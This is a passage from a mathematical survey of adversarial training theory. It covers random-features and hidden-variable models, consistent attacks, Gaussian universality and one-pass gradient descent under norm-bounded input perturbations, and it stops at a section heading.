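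Adversarial training also adds a norm penalty of its own. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the limit of gradient descent minimises ‖w‖₂ plus a multiple of ‖w‖⋆ that grows with ε, subject to ordinary margins of at least 1. At the largest budget for which the data are robustly separable, every algorithm norm gives the same classifier. The advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent therefore grew with the budget at first and then shrank.

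## Overparameterised models with random features or hidden variables

In every model so far, each input feature has exactly one weight. Adding weights therefore also changes the dimension of the task, and the ratio d/n cannot show what extra parameters do on their own. Random-features regression and the hidden-variable model remove this restriction. In both, the labels depend on d underlying variables, the model has N trainable weights, and N, n and d grow in proportion. A model is overparameterised when N exceeds n. (Many papers write p for N, but here p is the exponent of the attack norm.)

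### Regression on random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study a two-layer neural network with a random first layer that never changes. Its score is

f(x) = Σₖ wₖR(aₖ·x), with R(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π).

The N vectors aₖ are random unit vectors, and training adjusts only w. R is the ReLU, shifted so that its average output is zero. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the label is w*·x/√d plus noise of variance σ², with ρ = 1. Training minimises the worst-case squared loss under a Euclidean attack on x with budget ε, without a regulariser. The test attack has the same budget.

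A linear model would suit these labels better than a network, but a network allows N to vary while the task stays the same.

### How the attack passes through the nonlinearity

A hidden unit is active if aₖ·x is positive. The output of an active unit changes by the same amount as aₖ·x, and the output of an inactive unit is constant. Finding the worst perturbation δ is hard only because δ can switch units on or off.

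The perturbation δ can switch very few units. Let A be the matrix with rows aₖ. The squared shifts (aₖ·δ)² add up to at most ε² times the squared largest singular value of A, which stays bounded. At most a constant times d^(2/3) units can therefore move by more than d^(−1/3), and only about as many start within d^(−1/3) of zero. Hassani and Javanmard show that no trained weight exceeds a multiple of √(log d/d), so together these units change the score by an amount that vanishes like d^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors.

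For the remaining units the attack acts linearly. If D is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, the worst-case residual is

|y − f(x)| + ε‖AᵀDw‖.

D differs from one example to the next, but the norm hardly does. A single unit is active with probability ½, and two different units are both active with probability close to ¼. Averaging the squared norm with these probabilities gives

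T² = ‖b‖² + ¼‖w‖², with b = ½Aᵀw.

Hassani and Javanmard prove that ‖AᵀDw‖ is close to T for all but a vanishing share of the training examples, for all relevant w at once. (They write T² with the exact joint probabilities, which makes no difference in the limit.)

### The equivalent Gaussian problem

The features R(aₖ·x) are not Gaussian, so the CGMT does not apply yet. R(z) splits into ½z and a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and has variance ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.091. Hassani and Javanmard prove that replacing the remainders by independent Gaussian noise leaves the limiting errors unchanged. The network then becomes a linear model on correlated Gaussian features. Its linear part predicts b·x, and its residual on a fresh input has variance

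s² = σ² + ‖b − w*/√d‖² + 0.091‖w‖².

The robust error then follows from the formula for linear regression, with T in place of √q.

The CGMT reduces training to a max-min problem over five scalars, which contains a further one-dimensional maximisation. The terms from the examples are the same as in linear regression, but the terms from the weights depend on the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. These follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which depends only on N/d. For ε > 0, the solution determines s and T uniquely, and the trained network's robust error converges to the value given by the formula.

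One clear benefit of extra features is that they let the model reproduce the linear label more accurately, which no choice of w does well when there are few features. The smallest possible excess of s² over σ² falls from 0.45 at N = d to 0.14 at N = 3d and 0.01 at N = 30d.

Gradient descent on the original training objective, with d = 100, n = 300 and σ² = 0.5, gave robust errors very close to the theory.

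### Why more features can raise the robust error

Without an attack, this model shows double descent, and its error is lowest as N/n goes to infinity. Under attack, Hassani and Javanmard find a different pattern for n = 3d:

- With noiseless labels and ε up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 and then rises. The same happens with σ² = 0.5 and ε up to 0.05.
- With ε of 1 or more, the robust error rises from the start, peaks at some N > n and then declines. It never falls below 1 + σ², the error of a model that always predicts zero.

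With more data per dimension, the best model can have fewer weights than examples even under a weak attack. In one of their plots, the robust error rises over the whole range of N/n when ε = 0.1 and n = 100d or 1000d.

The equivalent Gaussian problem shows why, if N is much larger than both n and d. The network can then memorise the part of each training label that b·x misses by using the noise-like remainders. This takes weights of squared length only about Σᵢ(yᵢ − b·xᵢ)²/(0.091N), so fitting the training set is cheap. Among the vectors that fit it, ordinary gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest ‖w‖, whereas adversarial training favours the smallest T. Writing both criteria in terms of b gives two ridge regressions on the raw inputs:

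- ordinary training minimises Σᵢ(yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + 0.36d‖b‖²;
- adversarial training minimises Σᵢ(yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + 0.36(N + d)‖b‖².

The number 0.36 is 1 − 2/π. The penalty that minimises the standard error is σ²d, so at σ² = 0.5 ordinary training is close to the best choice. Under adversarial training, the penalty grows as features are added. At n = 3d and N = 10n, b retains roughly 85% of the true vector under ordinary training but only 20% under adversarial training. As N/n goes to infinity at any fixed ε > 0, b and w both vanish, and the robust error tends to 1 + σ². In this limit, the network reproduces its training labels but has almost no predictive power on other inputs.

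The attack penalises b because it can shift b·x by ε‖b‖. It barely penalises memorisation, because two inputs lie about √(2d) apart and a perturbation of constant length cannot move a training input out of the region where the network returns its memorised label.

The calculation also accounts for the effect of abundant data. A network needs a number of features proportional to d to represent the teacher, and a number proportional to n to memorise the training examples. When n is 100d, a network can therefore represent the teacher well with far fewer weights than examples.

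Extra features also explain how a trained network can do worse than predicting zero. In linear regression, a strong enough attack shrinks w to exactly zero. For N much larger than d, the budget at which this happens here is about

√(π/2)·√(1/(1 + σ²) + 1/α + 0.36N/n).

The first two terms are the same as in linear regression, and the third grows with N. An overparameterised network therefore keeps fitting noise at budgets where predicting zero would be safer.

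### Interpolation in low dimension

Memorisation does a different kind of damage when inputs lie close together. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, keep d fixed while n grows, spread the inputs over the unit cube and assume only that the true function is smooth. They consider every estimator that fits each training label to within δ, however many parameters it has. The lowest robust error that such an estimator can guarantee is of order

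ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + C,

where β measures the smoothness of the true function. Without the interpolation requirement, the first two terms are already unavoidable. The cost of interpolation C is the average, over test inputs, of the largest (|noise| − δ)₊² among the training points within distance ε. The attacker simply moves the test input onto a training input, where the estimator must return a noisy label.

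About nε^d training points lie within reach. If δ is bounded and this number is small, C is proportional to it. If the number is of order one or more, C does not vanish, and once the number exceeds a multiple of log n, C grows like log(nε^d). More data then increase the robust error at a fixed budget, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. C becomes negligible once δ exceeds a suitable multiple of √(log n), but a δ this large means a very loose fit.

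In one of their simulations with a single input variable and ε = 0.1, the robust error of an interpolating kernel estimator rose from 1.23 to 2.25 as n grew from 80 to 300, while that of a non-interpolating local polynomial estimator fell from 0.19 to 0.12. They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its standard error rose by 14%, while its robust error at ε = 0.1 more than doubled. The relative increase was smaller with seven predictors instead of two.

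That last result fits the theory, since a higher dimension leaves more room between points. In the proportional limit, a Euclidean attack of constant size reaches no training point, so this mechanism disappears. The harm in the random-features model comes from b shrinking.

Work by Bubeck and co-authors seems to suggest the opposite, because it shows that a model needs many parameters to interpolate data smoothly. Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model need not interpolate. A smaller model that leaves some training error can also be smooth.

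### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

The ordinary robust error includes attacks that move an input across the teacher's boundary. To exclude them, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro define a consistent attack as a perturbation δ within the budget that changes the model's prediction but not the teacher's score (w*·δ = 0).

Such an attack exists only if w differs in direction from w*. Since w*·δ = 0, the attack shifts the model's score by w·δ = (w − μw*)·δ for every number μ. The shift is therefore at most ε‖w − μw*‖⋆ for every μ, and convex duality shows that some δ attains the smallest of these bounds. Apart from inputs exactly at the limit, a consistent attack on x exists if and only if

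|w·x| ≤ ε·min over μ of ‖w − μw*‖⋆.

For a Euclidean attack, the minimum is the length of w⊥, the component of w orthogonal to w*. If w points exactly along w*, the model has no consistent attacks at any budget, although ordinary attacks still succeed near its boundary.

With noiseless labels and features of equal variance, w⊥ is √(1 − c²) times as long as w. The attack's reach κ then falls from ε to ε√(1 − c²), and with this κ the earlier formula for the boundary error gives the consistent boundary error. Adding the standard error gives the consistent robust error, which equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller budget ε√(1 − c²).

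At ε = 0.5, increasing c from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the ordinary boundary error from 0.240 to 0.263 but lowers the consistent boundary error from 0.136 to 0.101. Most of the extra inputs that an attacker can flip in the better-aligned model lie close to the teacher's boundary. If the features have unequal variances, a model is also more vulnerable when w⊥ lies in directions of low variance, where it adds little to the spread of the score.

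The condition w*·δ = 0 is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same, because an input can move towards the teacher's boundary without crossing it. The consistent errors are therefore lower bounds on the error under label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

### The hidden-variable model

To vary the number of weights, Vilucchio and colleagues let the labels depend on d hidden variables z, which the model sees only through N noisy features. In units where the hidden variables and the noise have variance 1, the label is the sign of w*·z/√d, with ρ = 1, and the score is w·x/√N. If N is at least d, the features are

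- xⱼ = √(N/d)·zⱼ + noise, for the first d features;
- xⱼ = noise, for the other N − d.

Raising N makes the informative features more precise and adds useless ones. If N is below d, the model's inputs include only N of the hidden variables, each with noise of variance 1.

The training attack perturbs the features, whereas the test attack perturbs the hidden variables. Weights on the pure-noise features add to the spread of the score but give the test attacker nothing to exploit. With P = ‖w‖²/N and q the variance of the score, the reach of a consistent Euclidean attack is

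κ = ε√((q − P − m²)/q).

The self-consistent equations resemble those of the block model, with informative and pure-noise features as the two blocks. For N ≥ d, a Euclidean training attack and a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the loss equations are

- m̂ = α√(2/π)·E[G(ηξ)]
- q̂ = (n/N)·E[G(ω)²]
- V̂ = −(n/N)·E[G′(ω)]
- P̂ = (n/N)·(ε/√P)·E[G(ω)]

with G, ω and η as in the replica calculation, and ε the training budget. Write D₁ = λ + P̂ + (1 + N/d)V̂ and D₂ = λ + P̂ + V̂. The mean squared weight is S₁ = (m̂² + (1 + N/d)q̂)/D₁² on the informative features and S₂ = q̂/D₂² on the others, and

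- m = m̂/D₁
- q = (1 + d/N)S₁ + (1 − d/N)S₂
- P = (d/N)S₁ + (1 − d/N)S₂
- V = (1 + d/N)/D₁ + (1 − d/N)/D₂.

The inputs are the ratios n/d and N/d, the loss, the penalty λ and the training budget. (The main theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues prints one denominator for both kinds of weight. The general version in their appendix keeps them apart.)

The linear loss again allows a solution by hand. With G = 1 and G′ = 0, the penalty and the training budget cancel, leaving

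c² = (2α/π)/K and κ² = ε²(1 + d/N)/K, where K = (1 + d/N)·2α/π + 1 + 3d/N.

The table gives the errors for α = 2 and a test budget of 0.5.

| N/n | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.123 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.399 |
| ∞ | 0.231 | 0.149 | 0.380 |

More features lower the standard error because they carry more information about the hidden variables. The consistent boundary error rises, partly because the model classifies more inputs correctly, which leaves more of them open to attack, and partly because the noise in the features contributes less to the spread of the score. The standard error falls by more than the boundary error rises.

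### Findings for tuned training

Vilucchio and colleagues solved the equations for training against maximum-coordinate attacks, tuning the ridge penalty and the training budget jointly in each setting. They compared the results with ten simulations at d = 500. All the errors fell as n/d grew. The curves for different N/d crossed, so no single number of features was best for every amount of data.

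As N/n increased over the plotted range, the consistent robust error fell, and it fell faster with more data. The consistent boundary error and the ordinary robust error rose, though the text describes the change as at most mild. The trends in the two consistent errors match those in the table above.

The paper also expands the errors for N/n → ∞ at fixed α, with logistic loss. In this expansion the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls, reversing both trends. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that the reversal may help explain contradictory observations about large networks. But the reversal relies on the overlap m vanishing like √(d/N), which would leave the classifier no better than chance on clean inputs. That can't be right for this model, because as N grows, the first d features become almost noise-free copies of the hidden variables, and even a plain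 average of the yᵢxᵢ reaches an alignment of c = 0.748 at α = 2.

The printed equation for m lacks a factor of √(N/d), although the signal enters the equation for q at full strength. With the factor restored, m tends to a positive constant and the leading terms behind the reversal disappear. Under the linear loss, both trends continue to the limit. Other losses might still produce a reversal, but the expansion is not evidence that they do.

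Two further checks go beyond the linear Gaussian setting. The first used a two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units instead of the linear classifier, and trained both layers in the ordinary way. The data still came from the hidden-variable model, with d = 1000, N between 1,000 and 16,000, and n/d equal to 2, 3 or 4. A numerical search found the consistent attacks, which were about a twentieth as long as the hidden vector. Averaged over ten runs, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error rose with N/n, while the consistent robust error fell.

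The second check used MNIST images of zeros and ones, and FashionMNIST images of sandals and ankle boots. A random nonlinear map turned each image into 784 hidden variables, and a linear classifier fitted to these variables served as the teacher. The student received noisy features of these variables, constructed as in the theory. The consistent boundary error again rose with N/d, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on n/d. The images make the hidden variables non-Gaussian, but the noise and the final labels are still artificial. Such a construction is hard to avoid, because identifying a consistent attack requires knowing w*.

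### Why the two analyses disagree

Extra parameters look harmful in the random-features model and partly helpful in the hidden-variable model. The set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Hassani and Javanmard | Vilucchio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Regression with squared loss | Classification with a margin loss |
| What extra weights add | Better approximation, more room to memorise | More precise features, more pure noise |
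| Training attack | On the input | On the N features |
| Test attack | Any perturbation of the input | Perturbations of the hidden variables, with or without the condition w*·δ = 0 |
| Regularisation | None; training budget equals test budget | Ridge penalty and training budget both tuned |

The choice of error explains much of the disagreement. The consistent robust error leaves out attacks along w*, so the fall in standard error largely determines how it changes. The ordinary robust error is the closest counterpart to what Hassani and Javanmard measure, and by that measure the tuned classifiers of Vilucchio and colleagues also get slightly worse as N/n grows.

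The loss matters because squared error increases when a prediction is too small, whereas shrinking all of a classifier's weights by the same factor does not reduce its accuracy. The space under attack matters because Hassani and Javanmard's training attack acts on the same input as the test attack, so it directly penalises the linear part b that carries the signal. In the hidden-variable model, the training attack penalises weights on both informative and useless features.

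Tuning probably explains the most extreme results. At large N, ordinary training on random features keeps most of the true vector, so someone who can choose the training budget could avoid the collapse towards zero by not training adversarially.

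## What the theorems assume and how far their predictions hold without it

The exact formulas assume Gaussian inputs, a convex objective, a fitted vector that minimises it exactly, and infinitely many dimensions. Real data and training do not meet all these conditions exactly. The table lists the settings the main papers cover.

| Work | Inputs | Labels | Loss | Training attack | Penalty | Proof method |
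|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and colleagues | Independent Gaussian | Linear plus noise | Squared | Euclidean | None | CGMT |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Random ReLU features of Gaussian inputs | Linear plus noise | Squared | Euclidean | None | Gaussian equivalence, then CGMT |
| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | Two-class Gaussian mixture | Class | Convex, decreasing | ℓp | None | CGMT |
| Taheri and colleagues | Gaussian or two-class Gaussian mixture | Teacher or class | Convex, decreasing | Euclidean or maximum-coordinate | Ridge | CGMT |
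| Tanner and colleagues | Correlated Gaussian | Noisy teacher | Convex, non-increasing | Matrix-weighted | Ridge | Message passing |
| Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues | Independent Gaussian | Noisy teacher | Convex, non-increasing | ℓp or matrix-weighted | ℓr or matrix-weighted | CGMT |
| Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro | Noisy Gaussian features of hidden variables | Teacher on hidden variables | Convex, non-increasing | ℓp | Ridge | Rigorous reduction to scalar equations |
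| Sabelli | Two-class Gaussian mixture, correlated | Teacher or class | Least squares, logistic and similar | Euclidean | Ridge | Limit of one-pass gradient descent |

### Where the proofs use Gaussian inputs

Gordon's theorem compares Gaussian variables, so it applies only when the data matrix is Gaussian. Splitting each input into parts along and orthogonal to w* also requires Gaussian inputs, because zero correlation between the two parts implies independence only in the Gaussian case. The error formulas also rely on the score of a new input being Gaussian.

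This last requirement often holds approximately, since a score is a sum of many terms wⱼxⱼ. If the features are independent, with mean zero, unit variance and bounded third moments, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the distance between the score's distribution and a Gaussian by a constant times

Σⱼ|wⱼ|³ / (Σⱼwⱼ²)^(3/2).

For k equal weights and no others, this ratio is 1/√k. How close the score is to Gaussian therefore depends on how evenly w spreads its weight across the features. With features equal to +1 or −1 and four equal weights, the score is exactly zero for 37.5% of inputs, which is impossible for a Gaussian with nonzero variance. With a thousand equal weights, the score's distribution is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian.

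Universality theorems extend this observation to a vector w that has been fitted to the same non-Gaussian data. Hu and Lu proved one in 2020 for models with random features. Their method, which goes back to Lindeberg's 1922 proof of the central limit theorem, replaces the training examples one at a time with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. Let v be the vector fitted to the other n − 1 examples. Since v is independent of example i, adding that example raises the summed training loss by roughly the Moreau envelope of the loss at the score v·xᵢ/√d. If this score is nearly Gaussian, swapping xᵢ for a Gaussian input hardly changes the expected increase. The n swaps together then change the average loss by an amount that vanishes in the limit.

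In *Universality of empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2022) show that the minimum training loss has the same limit as for Gaussian data if the minimiser lies in a domain of Gaussianity, a set of vectors over which the score of a random input is uniformly close to Gaussian. They tested this on random features and on features derived from a neural network's gradients. The simulated minimisers behaved as the condition requires even without a constraint to keep them in the domain, and the agreement with the Gaussian case also held for a non-convex training problem. In 2023, Dandi and co-authors extended universality to mixtures by replacing each cluster of the data with a Gaussian cluster of the same mean and covariance.

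### Losses that contain the norm of w

In these theorems, an example's loss depends on w only through the example's scores. Robust training puts ‖w‖⋆ inside every loss, so each loss also depends on w through this norm. Hassani and Javanmard point out that their problem falls outside Hu and Lu's setting for this reason, and also because their activation function is the ReLU, whereas Hu and Lu assume a smooth, odd one. They therefore adapt the proof. They prove that the minimum training loss with ReLU features converges to a number if and only if the minimum with the equivalent Gaussian features converges to the same number.

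Two objectives can have the same minimum but different errors at their minimisers, so Hassani and Javanmard add multiples of ‖w‖² and ‖b − w*/√d‖² to both, where b is the linear part of the network. The derivative of the minimum with respect to one of these multipliers is the squared norm it multiplies, evaluated at the minimiser. If the minima agree for all small multipliers, so do the two squared norms, which together determine the robust error. The proof also has to show that no weight is too large and that the sum of the weights is at most of order √(d/log d), so that the central limit theorem applies.

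This covers one loss, one attack and one kind of feature. The variable t from Gordon's argument may offer a way to extend it to raw inputs and a classification loss. At a fixed t, robust training is ordinary training with the loss g(margin − t) and the constraint ‖w‖⋆ ≤ t·d^(1/p*)/ε. Universality results that allow constraints on w then apply at each t, provided the constrained vectors lie in a domain of Gaussianity. Because the problem is jointly convex in w and t, the minimum over w is a convex function of t. Convex functions that converge at every point converge uniformly on bounded intervals away from the endpoints, so the minimum over t would also have the same limit as with Gaussian inputs.

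A full proof would still have to show that w stays in the domain, which the constraint alone does not ensure. Under a maximum-coordinate attack, ‖w‖⋆ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Among vectors of a given Euclidean length, this sum is smallest when only one weight is non-zero, which is the worst case for the central limit theorem. Sparsity is harmless if a fixed share of the weights stays non-zero as d grows, but it can matter in a simulation. For example, with an ℓ1 penalty, d = 1000 and α = 0.01, at most about ten weights are non-zero.

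Taheri and colleagues conjecture that their formulas hold for all sub-Gaussian data, that is, data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They tested a mixture in which every noise entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the standard and robust errors matched the Gaussian theory. They leave a proof to future work.

### Equal covariances, different errors

The conjecture must require the noise entries to be independent or nearly so. One counterexample multiplies each input's whole noise vector by a random scale, equal to 0.5 or 1.32 with probability one half each. The entries remain uncorrelated, with variance 1 and sub-Gaussian tails, but in the mixture model with ρ = 1 the classifier along w* misclassifies 12.4% of clean inputs instead of 15.9%. The error changes because all d features share the same scale, so summing over many features does not average it out.

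A Gaussian model can predict the standard error exactly and still be far off on the robust error. If the inputs of the noiseless teacher model have the same random scale, a classifier with alignment c = 0.8 keeps its standard error of 0.205, because scaling an input changes neither its label nor the sign of its score. But at κ = 0.5 the boundary error rises from 0.240 to 0.332, because half the inputs now have small scores, whose signs the attacker can easily flip.

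Adomaityte and co-authors analysed data of this kind without an attacker in 2023, including cases where the scale has such heavy tails that the features have infinite variance. Each input is Gaussian conditional on its scale, so the scalar equations still hold with an additional average over the scale. Some conclusions are also robust to the tails. For example, they found that the excess error of ridge regression decays with more data at the same rate for every scale distribution with a finite second moment.

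The same approach should work for robust training. An input with scale a has a fresh score of variance a²q, and as a training example it can move its own score by a²V instead of V. The attack's shift εP^(1/p*) does not depend on a, so it harms inputs with small scales most.

Predictions that assume a single Gaussian can also fail when the inputs form clusters. Pesce et al. (2023) found that whether a single Gaussian can stand in for a mixture of Gaussians depends on how w* aligns with the clusters' means and covariances. The substitution matters under attack because it can change how many inputs lie near the boundary. For example, take two round clusters with centres at distance 2 from the origin, and a classifier along the line through the centres. Only 6.1% of inputs have a score within 0.5 of the boundary, but the share is 17.7% for a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance,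 because it places more inputs between the clusters. The theorem of Dandi et al. avoids this error by keeping the clusters, but it requires every cluster's mean and covariance.

For more general data, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, trace the failure to the average of the fitted vector w over training sets. The fluctuation of w around this average adds an independent Gaussian term to the score of a fresh input, whatever the data, but the average itself adds a term that need not be Gaussian. The score is Gaussian in the limit only if this second term is. The argument relies on a conjectured extension of the CGMT to non-Gaussian data and assumes that w is itself asymptotically Gaussian.

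One of their simulations is directly relevant to adversarial regression. They fitted 50 examples with 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution, using the loss (1 − η)r² + η|r| for a residual r. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave the right test error at η = 0, even though the scores were visibly non-Gaussian, but the Gaussian prediction failed for positive η.

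The worst-case squared loss under an attack expands to

r² + 2ε‖w‖⋆|r| + ε²‖w‖⋆²,

with the score written as w·x. This mixes the same two functions of r. Squared loss is unusually tolerant of non-Gaussian data because its average depends only on means and covariances, and the attack adds a term that takes this tolerance away. The robust test error has the same problem. Its middle term contains the average of |r|, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation when r is Gaussian. If r always had the same absolute value, the factor would be 1.

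### Convexity and replica symmetry

The CGMT uses convexity to exchange a minimum and a maximum in its upper-tail bound. The message-passing proof uses it to conclude that a fixed point of the algorithm is a minimiser. In the replica calculation, convexity justifies replica symmetry, and for ridge-penalised classification under a Euclidean attack one can check this from the equations themselves. Physicists consider a replica-symmetric solution stable if small differences between replicas die out, which here requires

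α·E[(V·G′(ω))²] < 1.

From the definition of G, the number −V·G′(ω) is 1 minus the rate at which the proximal point moves with ω. For a convex loss, this rate lies between 0 and 1, so −V·G′ does too, and squaring it cannot make it larger. The left side is therefore at most

−αV·E[G′(ω)] = V·V̂ = V̂/(λ + V̂ + P̂),

which is below 1 whenever λ + P̂ is positive. Since P̂ is the attack's own ridge penalty, the condition holds at λ = 0 as well, as long as some examples still have a non-zero loss gradient.

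Without an attacker, the replica formula for convex problems also holds for some non-Gaussian data matrices. Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala prove it for rotationally invariant matrices, whose distribution does not change when their rows and columns are rotated. Such a matrix can have almost any bounded set of singular values, but its singular vectors must be completely random. Their proof covers strongly convex problems, and extends to other convex problems under a further concentration assumption.

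In 2025, Vilucchio, Dandi and co-authors proved the replica-symmetric formula for non-convex generalised linear models with Gaussian data, under the stability condition that physicists had proposed. In their proof, Gordon's lower-tail bound, which needs no convexity, shows that the training loss cannot fall below the predicted value, and approximate message passing finds a vector that attains it. They apply the formula to regression with outliers and prove that the non-convex Tukey loss, which limits the influence of any single example, outperforms the convex Huber loss.

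Solving the attack's inner maximum requires a non-increasing loss, but the loss need not be convex. A loss that levels off for badly misclassified examples would therefore still lead to a problem with a scalar shift, but the equation for that shift and the stability of the solution would need their own analysis.

The predictions do not yet extend to trained deep networks. The worst perturbation has no closed form, because it can change which hidden units are active in every layer. Hassani and Javanmard control this effect by keeping the first layer random, which bounds the inner product of any two of its unit weight vectors by log(d)/√d. Training the first layer can align these vectors with the teacher and with each other. It also makes the features depend on the training labels, so a fixed Gaussian model can no longer replace them. Training can also end at different minima depending on the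 algorithm and the starting point, whereas the equations above describe only the global minimum.

### Covariances that converge together

With correlated features, the scalar equations average over directions in feature space, each with a variance ψ and a defence entry Δ. Tanner and colleagues assume that the variances, the teacher's components and the entries of both attack matrices converge jointly. Separate convergence would not be enough, because the averages depend on how these values are paired. Suppose half the directions have variance 5 and half 0.2, while half the defence entries are 2 and half are 1. The average of Δ/ψ is 2.7 if the larger entries go with the larger variances, and 5.1 if they go with the smaller ones. This ratio governs how strongly training shrinks each feature, so the two pairings give different classifiers.

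Using only the diagonal of the defence matrix can give wrong answers when the matrix does not share its eigenvectors with Σₓ. For example, when the features are isotropic, every orthonormal basis is an eigenbasis of Σₓ, but the diagonal of the defence matrix still depends on the basis. Suppose the defence matrix has eigenvalues 0.2 and 1.8 in equal numbers, and λ + V̂ = P̂ = 1. In the matrix's own eigenbasis, the block model's formula for V averages 1/1.2 and 1/2.8, which gives the correct value of 0.595. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees within pairs of directions, one with each eigenvalue, makes every diagonal entry 1, and the same formula gives 0.5. The replica derivation of Tanner and colleagues avoids this problem for V because it contains the trace of Σₓ(λI + V̂Σₓ + P̂Σ)⁻¹, where Σ is the defence matrix, and this trace does not depend on the basis.

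Sabelli similarly assumes that the covariances of two classes commute. They then share eigenvectors, so the analysis can treat each eigendirection separately. For ℓp attacks, the original coordinates also matter, because a rotation changes the sum of absolute weights. A general covariance would couple the coordinates that the dual norm keeps separate. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues avoid this by assuming independent features of equal variance.

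### Budgets on real images

The theory assumes that the attacker's budget shifts the score by an amount comparable to the score's spread. Budgets used on images look much larger relative to that spread. A common benchmark on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, lets the attacker change each value by 8/255 of the brightness range. If a pixel's standard deviation is about a quarter of the range, the allowed change is 0.125 standard deviations per pixel, or a rescaled budget of about 7. For independent features and Gaussian-looking weights, κ would be 5.6, and the attacker could flip almost every prediction.

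The best adversarially trained networks classify more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. Independent features are a poor model of pixels, which vary together. An attacker who brightens every pixel by 8/255 shifts the mean brightness by 0.03 of the range. If mean brightness varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.12, this shift would be only a quarter of a standard deviation. The size of an attack should be compared with the spread of the score along the directions that a robust model uses. Only models with unequal variances, such as the block model, can represent that spread.

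For isotropic features, a larger budget makes the model vulnerable even to attacks that leave the teacher's score unchanged. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro show that if the inputs have length about 1 and ε stays fixed as d grows, the probability that such an attack exists tends to 1 for typical dense weight vectors that are not perfectly aligned with w*. For a Euclidean attack, this probability is 2Φ(ε√d·√(1 − c²)) − 1, where c is the alignment with w*. With d = 10,000, c = 0.99 and a perturbation a tenth as long as the input, the probability is 84%.

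### Gradient descent on the adversarial loss

The formulas describe the exact minimiser of the training objective, while practitioners train with stochastic gradient descent. Sabelli analyses a one-pass version for Euclidean attacks. At each iteration, a new example is perturbed in the worst way for the current w, and w is updated by a gradient step of size γ/d. Time t is the number of iterations divided by d, or equivalently the number of examples used per dimension. As d grows, the learning curve follows a system of ordinary differential equations.

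For squared loss and independent features of unit variance, the system reduces to two equations. With s² the squared error on a fresh clean input, define

A₁ = 1 + √(2/π)·ε√q/s and A₂ = ε² + √(2/π)·εs/√q.

Then

dm/dt = γ( A₁ρ − (A₁ + A₂)m ),
dq/dt = 2γ( A₁m − (A₁ + A₂)q ) + γ²·(robust error).

A₁ multiplies the ordinary gradient, so the attack speeds up learning. A₂ pulls w towards zero. Their ratio Λ = A₂/A₁ is an effective ridge penalty that is large while w is short and falls as the fit improves. The last term comes from the randomness of single examples.

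If the dynamics settle, they settle where

m = ρ/(1 + Λ) and q = m²/ρ + γ·(robust error)/(2(A₁ + A₂)).

This is a fixed-point equation, because Λ, A₁, A₂ and the robust error all depend on m and q. Sabelli derives a counterpart for general covariances in terms of the ratio √q/s, where √q now denotes the length of w. The printed version omits label noise, which adds σ² to s². The derivation assumes that the ratio converges over time. The paper proves that the ratio stays between positive bounds and supports its convergence with simulations.

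As γ goes to zero, the second term in q disappears and w becomes w*/(1 + Λ). Λ then has the same formula as in the best possible robust error for regression, so slow one-pass training finds the minimiser of the expected adversarial loss. The empirical minimiser at a finite α is different because it is fitted to the same examples repeatedly until their residuals become proximal points, and it has the estimation error of a finite sample. The two minimisers agree only as α goes to infinity.

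One-pass training at a fixed γ settles above the optimal robust error. For ρ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the optimum is 1.76, and the error settles at 1.80 for γ = 0.05 and at 1.96 for γ = 0.2. The empirical minimiser reaches 1.84 at α = 10. Sabelli describes the limit of gradient descent as a ridge regression solution, which is accurate for the component of w along any one eigendirection of the covariance, where the noise vanishes as d grows. But the noise summed over all d directions still adds to q, and at γ = 0.2 it lowers the alignment of w with w* from 1 to 0.88.

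Lowering the step size γ over time matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary least squares. Without label noise or an attack, every example's gradient is zero at w*, and a constant step size below a known limit always moves w closer to it. Under attack, the robust error at the optimum is positive even with noiseless labels, so updates on single examples keep moving w away from the optimum. Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser.

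Noiseless labels also give a simple picture of the limit for small γ. With independent features, w tends to w* itself for any budget up to √(2/π), about 0.80, and to zero for budgets above √(π/2), about 1.25. In between, the effective penalty is

Λ = (ε² − √(2/π)·ε)/(1 − √(2/π)·ε),

which equals 1 at ε = 1, so that w = w*/2. With label noise, shrinkage begins at any positive budget.

Neither theory covers the common practice of passing over a fixed training set several times and stopping before convergence. When gradient descent revisits an example, w already depends on that example's noise. If training runs long enough, with decreasing step sizes and a convex empirical objective that has a unique minimiser, w approaches that minimiser and the equations from Gordon's theorem apply again.

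### How large the dimension must be

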